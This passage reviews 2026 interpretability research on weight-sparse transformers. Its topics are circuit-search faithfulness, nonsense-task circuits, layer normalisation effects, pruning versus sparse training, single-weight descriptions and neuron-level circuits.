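In an independent replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found a serious problem with the search for circuits. Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the tasks, but only two did on the third, where the difference was also smaller.

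Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. After a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". There was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search had apparently assembled the behaviour itself by choosing which of thousands of nodes to switch on or off.

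Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. One attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every token in the circuit. In the circuit, one node indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name. A necessity test could miss this, because a node may be necessary in the full model for a different reason from the one the circuit suggests.

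In a third test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss found a circuit that simply chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. These circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

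Layer normalisation is part of the explanation. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes can have more influence than they had in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling improved results on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in another.

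These results weaken the argument that unnatural activations should mostly hurt performance, because a search can select the ones that happen to help. However, Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits in these models, and suggests that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori criticizes the search but leaves open whether weight-sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

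A commenter on the post proposed a harder sufficiency test in which an adversary chooses which of the other nodes to ablate, so as to raise the loss as much as possible. A circuit that depends on ablated nodes cancelling each other out should fail this test.

### Fewer weights without fewer units

Counting edges also favours sparse models in another way. Ten neurons reading from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network but may have only a handful in a sparse one. Some of the sixteenfold reduction could therefore come from removing weights, without the network using fewer units for the task. Drori counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models in most cases, but those models were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, which gave the search more nodes to choose from.

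*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a circuit's size can depend greatly on whether one counts weights or nodes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then retrained it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang found the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reproduced each model's decisions equally well. The pruned models' circuits had about a third or a ninth as many weights as the original's, but slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.9% of the total, compared with 15.0%).

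These circuits did capture something the model uses. Zhang reversed 93% of the damage from one pruning method by restoring the missing weights inside a class's own circuit, without retraining. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. The comparison also needed limits on layer normalisation, because the pruned circuits could look smaller without them.

Zhang's result doesn't contradict that of Gao and colleagues, because Gao's models were sparse during training, so training could organise their computation to suit that sparsity. Zhang suggests this explains the difference but didn't train a sparse image model to test it.

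The study also included a dense model that went through the same retraining without losing any weights. On a measure of how well single neurons separate classes, the original model scored 0.853, the retrained dense model 0.773 and the model with 70% of its weights removed 0.791. Comparing only the original and pruned models would suggest that removing weights made neurons less selective, but the retraining caused the drop.

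### Testing individual weights

A circuit covers one task, but the same weight may do something different in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights across broad samples of text in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They removed one weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. They kept the best of about 100 functions.

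They judged each function by restoring the weight only in certain places:

- *Recovery* is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the function says it matters.
- *Inverse* is the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else.

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues mattered for the words "import" and "from", and this description had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A description passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and it applied to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes a description that applies everywhere, which would otherwise get perfect scores.

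The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight's average score over ten new samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

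The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories. The sparse one had about six times as many weights that passed on ten samples. Without new text, the difference would have been less than twofold. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over more weights, so removing one often has an effect too small to measure reliably. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same order when they compared weights with effects of similar size, so this can't explain the whole gap.

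They also conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, because they count weights that are exactly zero as explained. This is weak evidence that the models are interpretable. If 99% of a model's weights were zero, 99% of its parameters would count as explained even if nobody understood any of the others.

A weight can pass the test without having a single meaning, because the function describing it can list unrelated groups of words. One form of description in the study checks whether a token is "th", "ode" or "b". A weight that matters equally for two unrelated groups fails if the function covers only one of them, since recovery and inverse are then both 0.5. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does, and the functions rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring tokens.

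In the study's Python model, one neuron fires mainly on numbers, so it would count as monosemantic on most scores. But its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Whether neurons are the right unit

Many researchers think scoring individual neurons is a mistake. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, the meaning of any one neuron matters little, and an evaluator should judge learned directions, such as SAE features, or whole circuits. A training method could then make the network interpretable without making any single neuron clearer.

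Arora and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those studies measured the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the layer's neurons together and has no nonlinearity acting on its separate coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's influence more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement.

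They add that an SAE only approximates the model, so its error leaves part of the computation unexplained, whereas neurons reproduce the computation exactly. Gao and colleagues also warn that circuits built from learned features may reflect the choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism.

In the experiment on state capitals, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. But the full circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

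A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural could also respond to chemical formulas, and a test on sentences about parents and athletes wouldn't reveal this. Sparse circuits of neurons show that neurons can be useful for tracing a computation, even if those neurons mix meanings.

Li and Subramani tested neuron circuits on six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions, in five language models. For each question, they selected the 10% of neurons with the most estimated influence, then kept those selected for at least half of the questions in a task. Removing these shared neurons usually hurt performance on the task much more than removing random neurons did, and more than removing another task's neurons did. This suggests that the neurons were fairly specific to their task, at least among these six.

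But the shared neurons typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one question. For attention heads and whole MLP layers, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on how the researchers estimated influence. Those larger units were much less specific, because different tasks relied on many of the same ones. The low figure for neurons doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Arora and colleagues, because their sentences followed a few fixed templates. In a preliminary test, learned features weren't both consistent and specific either.

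More than one circuit can pass the same test, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness and measures by how few connections two successful circuits share. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in dense and weight-sparse models trained to choose the next step of a simple logical proof. The dense and sparse models seemed to share many of their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than by chance.

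Sheng and Fu also found units that a sparse model used for proofs combining several rules but not for proofs with one rule. Removing these units lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on the single-rule ones. An evaluator can test a supposedly monosemantic neuron the same way, by removing it and measuring the loss on text that fits its label and on ordinary text. If the loss also rises on text unrelated to the label, the label omits part of what the network uses the neuron for.
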